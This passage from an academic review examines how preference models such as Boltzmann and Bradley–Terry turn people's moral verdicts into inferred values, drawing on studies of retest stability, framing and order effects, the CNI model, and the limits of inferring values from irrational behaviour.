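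Choosing and judging also differ in the consequences of a mistake. A chooser who picks the worse option loses the difference in value, so she has reason to take more care when the difference is large. A crowd worker loses no more by mislabeling a murder than by mislabeling a white lie. If verdicts on clear cases are still more accurate, the reason must be that large moral differences are easier to see, which is closer to Thurstone's view.

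Experiments outside morality suggest that ease of judgment can be enough. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses old experiments in which people guessed which of two cages a sample had come from. In one model, people guess at random 38% of the time and otherwise follow Bayes' rule. This model fitted badly, especially on easy cases, where people made fewer mistakes than it predicted. A logit model, in which errors become rarer as the evidence becomes clearer, fitted significantly better with the same number of parameters. Paying people for correct answers had a negligible effect. However, those guesses could be checked, unlike verdicts on the doctor.

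### What the formula takes for granted

Under the model, errors concentrate on close cases, and an even split implies that two options are almost equal in value. But a case can also be hard to judge when the options are not close in value. People might divide over whether to lie to the daughter because little is at stake either way, or because honesty and mercy both matter greatly and most people cannot see which matters more here, although one does. The formula assigns the same small difference in value to both situations.

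The model also cannot separate β from the scale of value, because it uses only their product. A difference of 1 at β = 2, a difference of 2 at β = 1 and a difference of 10 at β = 0.2 all produce 88% agreement. Pitis therefore calls any claim about the right β "vacuous without fixing the reward scale". If one woman condemns lies 88% of the time and another 73%, the first may be more careful or may think that lying is worse. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind will not show which explanation is right. Researchers usually fix one of the two numbers by convention, often by setting β to 1, and the units of the values they report depend on that choice.

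The probabilities also don't show how many times better one option is. Noothigattu and colleagues make this objection to a study of kidney allocation by Rachel Freedman and others, who asked 289 people to compare types of patient and used the resulting weights to decide between otherwise equal matchings. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, the odds are nine to one, but that doesn't mean saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. In the Boltzmann model, the odds fix only the difference between the two values, which is about 2.2 units (the natural logarithm of 9) at β = 1. The values could be 2.3 and 0.1, or 102.2 and 100. Adding up the odds as if they were values would imply that one young patient outweighs eight old ones, a comparison nobody in the survey was asked to make.

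Agreement close to 100% is even less informative about size. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) compares removing an obvious spelling mistake from a chatbot's answer with removing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the improved version in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the improvements as equally important. The paper also reports that Bradley–Terry scores were poor predictors of how strong people said their preferences were.

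The differences must also add up. If 73% of people judge A better than B and 73% judge B better than C, the model requires 88% to judge A better than C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review of how language models learn from people's comparisons, notes that human preferences can instead run in a circle when different considerations dominate different comparisons. No set of values can reproduce a circle. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to such data gives the closest predictions the model can make, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. The moral ranking can therefore depend on which pairs researchers ask about. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 70% to 30%, and researchers ask about all three pairs equally often, the fit gives the options equal value. If they hardly ever ask about C and A, it ranks A first and C last.

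The model's most morally significant assumption is that, as long as β is positive, a person is more likely than not to judge any given comparison correctly. With enough people, the majority is therefore always right. The model cannot represent a town where 70% of people wrongly think slavery is permissible, and a learner that asked more of them that one question would only become more confident that slavery is permissible. The assumption may be harmless on the personal-values reading, since a person who mostly condemns lying probably does disvalue it, but it is a substantial claim about human moral competence on the independent-fact reading.

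*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's values as uniform noise, even when the cause is a systematic bias, and proposes altering β instead. Lowering β makes a suspect verdict count for less. But with any positive β, a vote for one option is never evidence for the other, and a negative β would imply that people are wrong more often than right on every question it applied to.

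### One set of values for many people

So far we have assumed that everyone who gives a verdict is trying to judge the same values. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) ask what a learner gets by fitting a single set of values to verdicts from people whose values differ. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the learner's data, such as the annotator's identity, her mood or the criterion she was applying.

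With unlimited data in which every pair is equally common, the fitted values provably rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. At the best fit (leaving aside a small adjustment that keeps the values finite), each option's predicted wins against all its rivals must add up to the wins it actually received. An option with more total wins therefore needs a higher value, regardless of who chose it or how much they cared.

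Their numerical example can describe three rules about what doctors tell families. Suppose a strict honesty rule is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the other 40%. A flexible rule is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the remaining 10%, all of whom value strict honesty at 0. A third rule, which lets each doctor decide, is worth 2 to everyone.

| Rule | Average value | Share of verdicts against the other two | Borda score |
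|---|---|---|---|
| Strict honesty | 6 | 60% and 60% | 0.57 |
| Flexible | 2.8 | 40% and 90% | 0.60 |
| Up to the doctor | 2 | 40% and 10% | 0.33 |

Strict honesty has the highest average value and beats each rival by a majority, yet the fitted model ranks the flexible rule first because that rule beats the third option, leaving it to the doctor, by a wide margin. If the researchers had left out the third option, strict honesty would have come first. Supporters of strict honesty could also put it first by lying, if more than one in six of them said that leaving it to the doctor was better than the flexible rule.

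A minority with a lot at stake can lose out in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications and learns from their feedback. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Poorer students then miss information they need to afford college, in exchange for a little convenience for the majority.

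No algorithm could recover the average values from comparisons alone. Suppose everyone gives the truth a value of 0. In one population, half give the lie 3 and half give it −1, so the lie is better on average. In another, half give it 1 and half give it −3, so it is worse on average. Both populations split evenly when asked to compare the two, so the learner receives identical data.

It is less clear that the average is the right target. Borda count gives little extra weight to extreme values, which hurts the students who need grants but also limits the influence of fanatics. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging also assumes that one person's unit of value equals another's. We cannot establish a common unit from verdicts, because they identify only the product of each person's β and her scale.

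Ordinary noise distorts the ranking much less. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, and that distribution is not too unusual, the fitted ranking agrees with the average values. Thurstone's Gaussian errors meet this condition, and Siththaranjan and colleagues treat them as one more kind of hidden context. The fitted ranking can depart from the average values when the noise depends on the option, as it does when people disagree sharply about strict honesty and hardly at all about leaving things to the doctor.

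Their own remedy estimates a spread of values for each option instead of a single number. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with no label showing which. GPT-3.5, a language model, had relabelled half of the data so that the question didn't give the criterion away. An ordinary fit scored a harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of 187 test pairs. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its estimated spread lowered this to 13%. The spread shows where verdicts conflict, but the cause could be different values, different criteria or confusion. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the different types of annotator behind them, and that doing so would require people to rank three or more answers at a time.

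### Changing what happens between value and verdict

Some recent critics keep the formula but question the values that go into it. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, study how people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, some people cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, while others simply counted the features in each patient's favour. A model that adds a fixed value for each dependent would predict a strong preference for a patient with four dependents over a patient with one, but someone who ignores the number of dependents would see no difference.

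Cousins and colleagues therefore split the judgment into two stages. A person first edits each feature, for instance by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some", and then combines the edited features by a fixed rule, which can be Bradley–Terry. Their models predicted decisions about as well as earlier models or better, and also show which editing rule each person seems to use. When judgments are averaged over many people, the effects of these rules could look like noise around a smooth set of values, even though nobody holds those values.

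*More Than Irrational* (2025) explains apparently irrational behaviour by imperfect memory. Someone who forgot that the daughter had begged for the truth might defend the lie for reasons that made sense given what she remembered. To model her verdict, the learner has to infer what she remembered as well as what she values. The method assumes that both the person and the learner know how the situation works, which is a strong assumption in a moral dispute where people also disagree about the facts.

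A model can also let people decline to answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes one in which a person may call two options incomparable when the difference in value is too small for her to detect. In the Boltzmann model, she must pick one, at close to even odds. Most surveys also require a choice, so a fifty-fifty split can come from a hundred people who could not tell which option was better or from a hundred who were firmly divided.

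## How often do people contradict their own moral judgments?

Retest stability, or how often a person gives the same verdict when asked again, is the most direct evidence about random variation within a person. Researchers can use it to distinguish a hundred undecided people from a hundred firmly divided ones by counting how many switch sides.

### Ten sessions of kidney allocation

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They ran two studies, each with up to ten sessions over two weeks and 60 questions per session. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second, so anyone who finished the second study judged each of those pairs twenty times. To make the repeats harder to spot, the researchers shuffled the order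 of the patients' features and swapped the patients' left-right positions. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed data from the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

A person's score for each repeated pair is the percentage of presentations in which they chose the patient they picked more often. Someone who picks the same patient 16 times out of 20 scores 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who tossed a coin every time would average about 59% over 20 presentations, because 20 tosses rarely split evenly.

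People gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time on pairs that nearly everyone judged the same way. On controversial pairs, they went against it around 10–18% of the time, according to the paper's summary, though its case-by-case figures are a little lower, at 10–14% for the four pairs that strongly divided people. Individuals varied a great deal. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer on any of the six pairs, while a few split their answers almost evenly on a controversial pair.

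### Could everyone be the same noisy judge?

In S2C1, one of the controversial pairs, Patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant, has two elderly dependents, has waited five years, could work 10 hours a week afterwards and is of normal weight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependent, has waited seven years, could work 30 hours a week and is overweight. Across all sessions, 63% of answers favoured A and 37% favoured B.

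Under a Boltzmann model with one set of values and one β for everybody, this split implies that A is slightly better, by 0.54 units at β = 1. In this model, each of the 52 people picks A with probability 0.63 on every occasion. Over twenty presentations, such a person would give their own more frequent answer about 64% of the time on average, but the observed figure was 86%. Some people saw the pair fewer times, which raises the predicted figure, but only to 66% for ten presentations.

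The model also fails to explain the twenty people who gave the same answer to S2C1 every time. A judge who picks patient A with probability 0.63 has about a 1 in 100 chance of choosing the same patient ten times in a row, and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so twenty times in a row.

People differ from one another in lasting ways. Comparing two answers from the same person with two answers from different people shows how much of the split these differences account for. If a person chooses A with probability p, two of their answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which averages about 22% for S2C1 across the people in the study. Two answers from different people differ about 47% of the time (2 × 0.63 × 0.37).

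| Pair | Split of answers | Own more frequent answer | The same, if everyone were one noisy judge | Two answers from one person differ | Two answers from different people differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C1 | 63–37 | 86% | 64% | 22% | 47% |
| S2C2 | 53–47 | 86% | 59% | 20% | 50% |
| S2C3 | 72–28 | 88% | 72% | 18% | 40% |

Boerstler and colleagues don't report the last three columns, which are calculated from their published averages, standard deviations and number of answers. If there were no lasting differences between people, the last two columns would match. In all three pairs, the figure for one person is a bit less than half the figure for different people. Slightly more than half of the disagreement therefore comes from stable differences between people, and the rest comes from people disagreeing with themselves.

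A learner can average out wavering by asking each person the same question several times. Asking more people would give a better estimate of the 63–37 split but wouldn't remove the lasting differences behind it. Wavering also limits how well any model can predict single answers. A model that correctly predicted each person's usual answer to S2C1 would still get 14% of their answers wrong.

### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

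In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to judge the same acts twice, six to eight days apart. In each of six dilemmas, a character could cause one person's death to save five others. The 288 people in the analysis rated whether the character should do it on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The researchers renamed the characters for the second session so that the stories would seem less familiar.

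On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale between the two occasions, ranging from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The ratings that crossed moved by an average of 3.6 points, more than half the scale, so these were not mainly shifts from slightly for to slightly against. Still, 46% of people didn't cross the midpoint on any of the six dilemmas.

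The 14% figure measures changes between two occasions, so the comparable figures for kidneys are the 18–22% in the table. The kidney figures are probably higher because Boerstler and colleagues picked those pairs to divide people and gave undecided people no neutral option. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two general moral questionnaires were about as stable as answers to sacrificial dilemmas, so the dilemmas don't seem to produce unusually unstable answers.

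People might reverse a verdict because they have thought of a good reason to. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by bringing 241 of the participants back for a third round. Someone persuaded by a reason should stay persuaded, but the odds of a reversal in the third round were about five times higher for verdicts that had already been reversed once. When asked, 16% of people said that they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, but they accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. These self-reports are weak evidence, because people don't always know why their judgments change, but they are consistent with the third-round result. Most of the reversals seem to come from people who could have given either verdict each week.

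### Which cases people waver on

The Boltzmann model predicts that people waver most when two options are close in value. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, then used those weights to calculate the gap between the two patients' scores for that person. On the controversial pairs, people with larger gaps gave more stable answers, with a correlation of 0.43. This test is partly circular because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. Repeated switching on one pair would by itself pull that person's estimated scores for the two patients together.

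A larger study avoids the problem. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran up to five sessions in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, with eight features describing each patient. They analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Each session again repeated six pairs twice. The researchers estimated each person's weights only from the other pairs, and still found that people changed their answers more when the two patients' scores were close. On average, people went against their usual choice in 6% to 20% of answers, depending on the repeated pair. The rate was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and higher when the features were evenly matched.

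This is good support for the idea that errors concentrate on close cases, at least within one person. Boerstler and colleagues point out that it also creates a practical difficulty, because people's answers are least stable on the hard cases, which are the most informative about how someone trades one consideration against another. Verdicts on easy cases provide little information about these trade-offs because almost any set of weights would produce them.

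Haste explains little of the inconsistency in these samples. People took longer when they went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for S2C2, for example, and leaving out the quick answers didn't raise stability. Unnoticed clicks on the wrong patient also seem unlikely to explain it, because people in the second study had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Complexity alone is not the cause, since people were 99% stable on one pair that differed in all five features, most of which favored the same patient.

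But these participants were unusually diligent. Both teams threw out sessions in which people failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to a patient whose life it would shorten. Fewer than a third of the 1,410 people in Keswani and colleagues' study passed the checks and completed three sessions. People who answer only once, for a few cents, could well give noisier answers.

### Slips, drift and changes of mind

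People's underlying values might stay the same even if they waver on single cases. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients (5.76 million pairs in the second study). Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of the pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people.

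The small gap between those figures surprised the researchers, but it probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others. The models used to compare different people were each trained on all of one person's sessions, while those used to compare a person with themselves were each trained on a single session, and models trained on less data are less accurate.

Models trained on sixty answers would disagree somewhat even if the person always decided the same way. To allow for this, the researchers simulated a judge who follows a fixed list of rules, first favouring whoever has waited longer, then whoever has more dependents, and so on. The judge's session models agreed on 89% of pairs, compared with 80% for real people. Boerstler and colleagues take this gap as evidence that real people change how they decide from one session to the next. The evidence is weaker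 than it looks, because the simulated judge never makes mistakes, and a person with constant values who sometimes errs on close cases would also fall short of 89%.

Drift grows with time, so it should show up differently from slips. Keswani and colleagues found that two models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was only −0.12 and the study covered at most two weeks. They also found that people with more stable answers, about half of the sample, relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them.

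Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. These people may have grown tired and started ignoring the rest of the information, in which case their early verdicts are better evidence of what they value. Or they may have worked out what they cared about by making the choices, in which case their later verdicts are better evidence. A likelihood model that treats every session alike assumes that neither happened. The choices don't show which explanation is right, and the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

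On some questions, people may have no settled judgment to contradict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases where annotators scored the same chatbot answer differently on two occasions. It attributes 57% of these cases to "non-attitudes", where the annotator had no real opinion, and another 32% to preferences made up on the spot. One annotator gave scores of 63 and 85 to an answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person. The paper looked only at inconsistent ratings, most of which were not moral verdicts, so its figures don't show how common non-attitudes are. Non-attitudes still affect what a learner infers, because averaging such ratings over many occasions produces a precise number that doesn't reflect a real opinion.

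### Memory and stable mistakes

People may repeat a verdict because they remember it, which would make their judgment look more stable than it is. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked people the same ordinary survey question twice, about 20 minutes apart. They found that 60% could reproduce their earlier answer, and estimate that 17% did so because they remembered it. Memory may have less effect over longer gaps. They describe an experiment in which health questionnaires gave similar retest results after two days and after two weeks.

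In the kidney studies, the same pair could come up twice in one session, so people may have remembered their first answer. One person's answers to S2C1 differ 22% of the time, while different people's answers differ 47% of the time. For memory alone to explain this gap, people would have to copy a remembered answer at least half the time a pair was repeated. That seems unlikely, given the shuffling and the sixty similar pairs in each session, but a smaller amount of copying would be hard to detect. People also like to be consistent. In *Unraveling the neural basis of repeated moral decisions*, participants tended to repeat their earlier choices, though they didn't need to remember them because the experimenters showed them a running count.

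More seriously, a retest can't detect a bias that stays the same, a limitation that also applied to the verdicts on the doctor's lie. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order of the features, so any effect of order would show up as inconsistent answers. But wording that always favoured the same patient would make people look more stable.

Contradictions put a lower limit on the error rate. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that two incompatible verdicts on the same act can't both be correct, so if 14% of pairs of verdicts conflict, at least 7% of verdicts are wrong. They don't set an upper limit, because someone who chooses the same patient 86% of the time could be right 86% of the time or only 14%.

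## How can a model correct for bias, and how does it know what is bias?

Researchers can detect stable biases that a retest misses by changing a feature of the question that shouldn't matter and giving each version to a different random group. If one group's verdicts are consistently harsher, the feature influenced them, and a learner can include that influence in its likelihood model. But someone first has to decide that the feature shouldn't matter, which is easy for question order and much harder for the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

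### Philosophers and the order of questions

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave pairs of moral scenarios to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which scenario came first. Some pairs were trolley problems, in which someone can kill one person to save several. Others contrasted an action with an omission, such as snatching away a drowning person's life vest versus failing to offer him one. Order affected all three groups by similar amounts. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports that reversing the trolley cases moved philosophers' answers by 19 percentage points, and moved the answers of a subgroup with ethics PhDs by 25 points.

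*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a second study, which recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, Switch, a person can save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In another, Push, the person can save the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. A third, Drop, replaces the push with a trapdoor. Each participant rated Switch and one of the other two from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

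People who saw Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, slightly on the good side of neutral. Those who had just judged Push or Drop rated it 4.2, slightly on the bad side. The rating of Push hardly depended on order (5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second). People who have just condemned the push seem to judge the switch more harshly to match, but people who have just accepted the switch don't seem to excuse the push. As a result, 45% rated the two acts equally when Push came first, but only 24% did when Switch came first.

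Wording had an even larger effect. Participants read about a disaster that would kill several hundred people, and chose between saving 200 for certain and a gamble that would save 200 on average. In the first such question, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when the same options were described by how many would die. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

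The effects of order and wording were no smaller among ethics specialists, people who claimed expertise on these problems, or people who said that their opinions had been stable beforehand, though the study could have missed modest differences between these subgroups. Half of the participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering and consider how they would respond to other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others over the trolley cases, but order and wording influenced them just as much. Rawls hoped to obtain trustworthy data by selecting competent judges and considered judgments. These participants fit his description fairly closely, except that they judged hypothetical cases, and they still showed the biases.

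The wording may be relevant. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, it makes sense to prefer the certain option in the first case and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people should then respond to each wording the same way whether it comes first or second, but choices moved towards fifty-fifty when the question came second. They accept that some other explanation could make these answers rational.

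### A bias term in the formula

The simplest correction adds a term to the Boltzmann formula:

P(A judged better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β(u_A − u_B) + bx))).

Here x records the feature that shouldn't matter, and b is the strength of its influence. For the disaster question, let A be the gamble and B the certain option, and let x be 1 when the question mentions deaths and −1 when it mentions people saved. The values u_A and u_B are the same under both wordings. If we treat the philosophers as a single judge with β = 1, their 79% and 32% rates of choosing the gamble give b = 1.04 and u_A − u_B = 0.29. If wording had no influence, 57% would choose the gamble.

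With this term, a learner can conclude the opposite of what the majority supports. If 60% of people choose the gamble when the question mentions deaths, and b is 1.04, the answers are evidence that the certain option is better. Lowering β for suspect verdicts, as one proposal for chatbot training does, could reduce the majority's weight but not reverse the conclusion.

However, setting x to 1 and −1 assumes that the two wordings distort judgment equally in opposite directions. Other assumptions fit the same two percentages exactly.

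| Assumption | Value of the gamble minus value of the certain option | Share choosing the gamble without bias |
|---|---|---|
| Both wordings distort equally | +0.29 | 57% |
| Only the wording about deaths distorts | −0.75 | 32% |
| Only the wording about people saved distorts | +1.33 | 79% |

The experiment measures the gap between the two wordings, but doesn't show what people would say if nothing distorted their judgment. The same is true of the trolley cases. People who have already considered Push have thought about more of what is at stake when they rate Switch, so the 3.2 from people who see Switch first isn't necessarily the undistorted judgment.

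### Separating inaction from norms

Researchers can change the order or wording of a question without changing the act it describes. They can't change whether someone acts or doesn't act in the same way, because that difference is part of what people are judging. *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) cites a finding by Ritov and Baron that many people oppose a vaccine whose side effects would kill half as many people as the disease it prevents. Those who oppose it could be following a rule against causing deaths or could be reluctant to do anything at all.

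Gawronski and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, designed the CNI model (for consequences, norms and inaction) to tell these apart. Each dilemma comes in four versions, in which a norm either forbids or requires an action and the action has either better or worse consequences than doing nothing. In one version, a surgeon could kill one patient to give his organs to several others. In another, the surgeon could stop a colleague from doing so.

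The model describes each answer as the end of a branching tree. With probability C, a person picks the option with the better consequences. If she doesn't, she follows the norm with probability N. Otherwise, she does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I, so an I of 0.5 means she has no general preference for either. The probability that she reaches the last branch and acts is g = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). The table gives the probability of acting in each version, with percentages calculated from one study's estimates. In that study, some participants judged whether the action was right (C = 0.20, N = 0.39, I = 0.48), while others said what they would do (C = 0.25, N = 0.33, I = 0.61).

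| Version | Probability of acting | Asked to judge | Asked what they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids, consequences better | C + g | 45% | 45% |
| Norm forbids, consequences worse | g | 25% | 20% |
| Norm requires, consequences better | C + (1 − C)N + g | 77% | 69% |
| Norm requires, consequences worse | (1 − C)N + g | 57% | 44% |

The first row is the standard dilemma. Researchers who used only that version would have found no difference between the two questions, but all four versions together show that people were more reluctant to act when asked about their own conduct. Only the rise in I was clearly significant, and it appeared again in a second study, from 0.44 to 0.58. This is mildly reassuring for a learner that collects verdicts, because when people judged an act, their answers showed little or no general preference for inaction, and in the second study they leaned slightly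 towards action.

Baron and Goodwin object that a preference for inaction isn't separate from following norms. Anyone who consistently applies the norm "First, do no harm" will refuse to act in many dilemmas. They also doubt that the reversed versions are fair comparisons. A surgeon's duty not to kill a patient is much stronger than her duty to stop a colleague from killing one, so a person who weighed both duties correctly would seem biased against acting.

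Baron and Goodwin's other complaint concerns "perverse" answers, which go against both the norm and the consequences when the two agree. In one of the original studies, about 30% of answers to the two versions where they agree were perverse. Baron and Goodwin asked 100 people what someone should do in several scenarios, and then which outcome was better and whether a moral rule favoured either option. In two scenarios from Gawronski and colleagues, 26–40% of answers to such versions were perverse by the original classification, but only 4–9% were perverse by the respondents' own. In one of these scenarios, a drug would stop a virus from spreading but kill the infected student, and some respondents wanted to quarantine her instead. So part of what looks like a bias may be disagreement about the case. But the respondents might have described the norms and outcomes to justify the answers they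 had just given, a tendency Baron and Goodwin suspect in the versions where norm and consequences conflict.

In *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (2020), Gawronski and colleagues concede that a preference for inaction can express a moral principle, and say that the model's I parameter only describes a pattern of answers. They also accept that duties to prevent harm are usually weaker than duties not to cause it, but regard this as something the model measures, not a flaw in it. They reject the respondents' own classifications because people can act in line with a norm without consciously thinking of it. They point out that the model fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies. However, they now advise against using one of the six original dilemmas, about paying a ransom, because changing its norm didn't have the intended effect. Baron and Goodwin (2021), in a response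 also titled *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, maintain that the method needs many perverse answers, and that these come from ambiguous scenarios.

Good fit doesn't settle the dispute. Gawronski and colleagues acknowledge that they could put the three branches of the tree in any order and fit the data equally well. If norms come before consequences, the estimates for people asked to judge change from C = 0.20 and N = 0.39 to C = 0.30 and N = 0.31. Norms then appear about as influential as consequences, instead of nearly twice as influential. The estimate of I, the reluctance to act, stays the same, but a learner still has to decide whether to correct for it, which depends on whether the reluctance is a mistake or a principle.

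### People who plan badly

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they infer what people want from what they do. They call whatever turns a person's values into behaviour, including her mistakes, a *planner*. In one planner, the Boltzmann model, all mistakes are random. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes others with specific flaws. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used Bayesian inference to jointly estimate a person's preferences and flaws, including hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to whatever comes soonest.

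Suppose a man divides the value of anything by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday he compares two ways to spend the coming Sunday. Staying at home is worth 6 that same day. Visiting his sick mother is worth 10, but he will only feel good about it the day after. On Monday, staying at home seems worth 6/7, or about 0.9, and the visit 10/8, or about 1.3, so he promises to go. On Sunday, staying at home seems worth 6 and the visit only 5, so he breaks his promise. A Boltzmann learner that watched fifty such Sundays would conclude that he prefers staying at home. A learner whose planner includes the discounting can explain both why he promises to visit and why he stays at home, and infers that he values the visit more.

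This works if the designer has listed the right flaws. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the flaws instead, using a flexible planner that can represent many kinds of mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two assumptions that make this possible. The first is that the person is nearly rational, so the learner can start from a Boltzmann planner and adjust it to fit the person's behaviour. The second is that the learner has been told what people want in some tasks, so it can learn a planner from their behaviour there and apply it to new tasks. For moral verdicts, the second assumption requires the designer to already know the answers to some questions.

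### Is it a bias or a duty?

A car with failed brakes is about to hit a group of pedestrians, and can swerve into a smaller group. A woman considers many cases like this one and endorses swerving 30% of the time. A model with a bias term can explain her answers by giving swerving a value of +1, because it saves lives, and adding −1.85 for a bias towards inaction. A model without a bias term can represent her as recognising a duty not to intervene, which gives swerving a net value of −0.85. At β = 1, both predict that she will endorse swerving with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.85)), or 0.30. But a car that acts on her values should swerve if the first model is right and stay on course if the second is.

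The learner could ask about different numbers of pedestrians. Suppose each additional life saved adds 0.5 to the value of swerving, which means that swerving saved two additional people in the cases so far. If it saved four more people than staying on course, she would endorse it 54% of the time. With enough answers, the learner could estimate both the 0.5 and the −1.85 precisely, but it still could not tell whether the −1.85 is a bias or a duty. If it is a bias, the car should swerve to save even one additional person. If it is a duty, the car should swerve only to save at least four. Fits to the Moral Machine, a mass online survey about self-driving cars, include a penalty for swerving that could also be either a bias or a duty.

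The learner could vary x to measure the effect of wording, but swerving is an action in all of these cases. Every possible set of answers has the same probability under both models, so the evidence ratio between them is always 1.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a planner and a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every action in every situation. Even if the learner is given exactly what the person would do in every situation, every reward function is compatible with this behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. Even a cautious learner can't guarantee a small loss, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the data makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

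Scientists often meet this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. Applied to the woman who judged the car, they are:

- She values nothing, and her planner is a list of her answers.
- She values giving exactly the answers she gives, and never makes a mistake.
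- She values the opposite of every answer she gives, and always picks the option she values least.

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her answers, and these explanations contain little else. A sensible explanation must also record how strong each bias is and when it occurs. For example, irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details make the sensible explanation longer, but they call this part a conjecture.

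We can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their exact opposite, and showing this doesn't require the conjecture. If we start with a sensible explanation and reverse both the values and the planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of what it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. The same problem arose with crowds when the learner didn't know whether their reliability was 0.7 or 0.3.

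Both explanations of the 30% are sensible, so the theorem isn't needed to rule out either. If anything, the duty explanation is simpler, because it needs one number (−0.85) and the bias explanation needs two. But a learner who always reasoned this way would attribute every consistent pattern to a person's values, including the influence of question order.

Some replies propose a better measure of simplicity. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in some languages the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but such a language would already have to contain the answer. Counting a program's running time makes little difference, because the absurd explanations have efficient versions too. One could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That rules out the three explanations above, but not others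 that divide the complexity more evenly, and we have no good reason to expect a person's values and flaws to be about equally complex.

A more promising reply is to look at how people reach their decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to stay in against Bob, who has been playing confidently. She might want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that he is probably bluffing. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Her decision is the same either way, but the calculation is different. A learner that could see the calculation could tell which she wanted, provided it also knew which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour.

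People do work out what others want, and they often agree about who is being irrational. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what someone wants.

### Choosing what to correct

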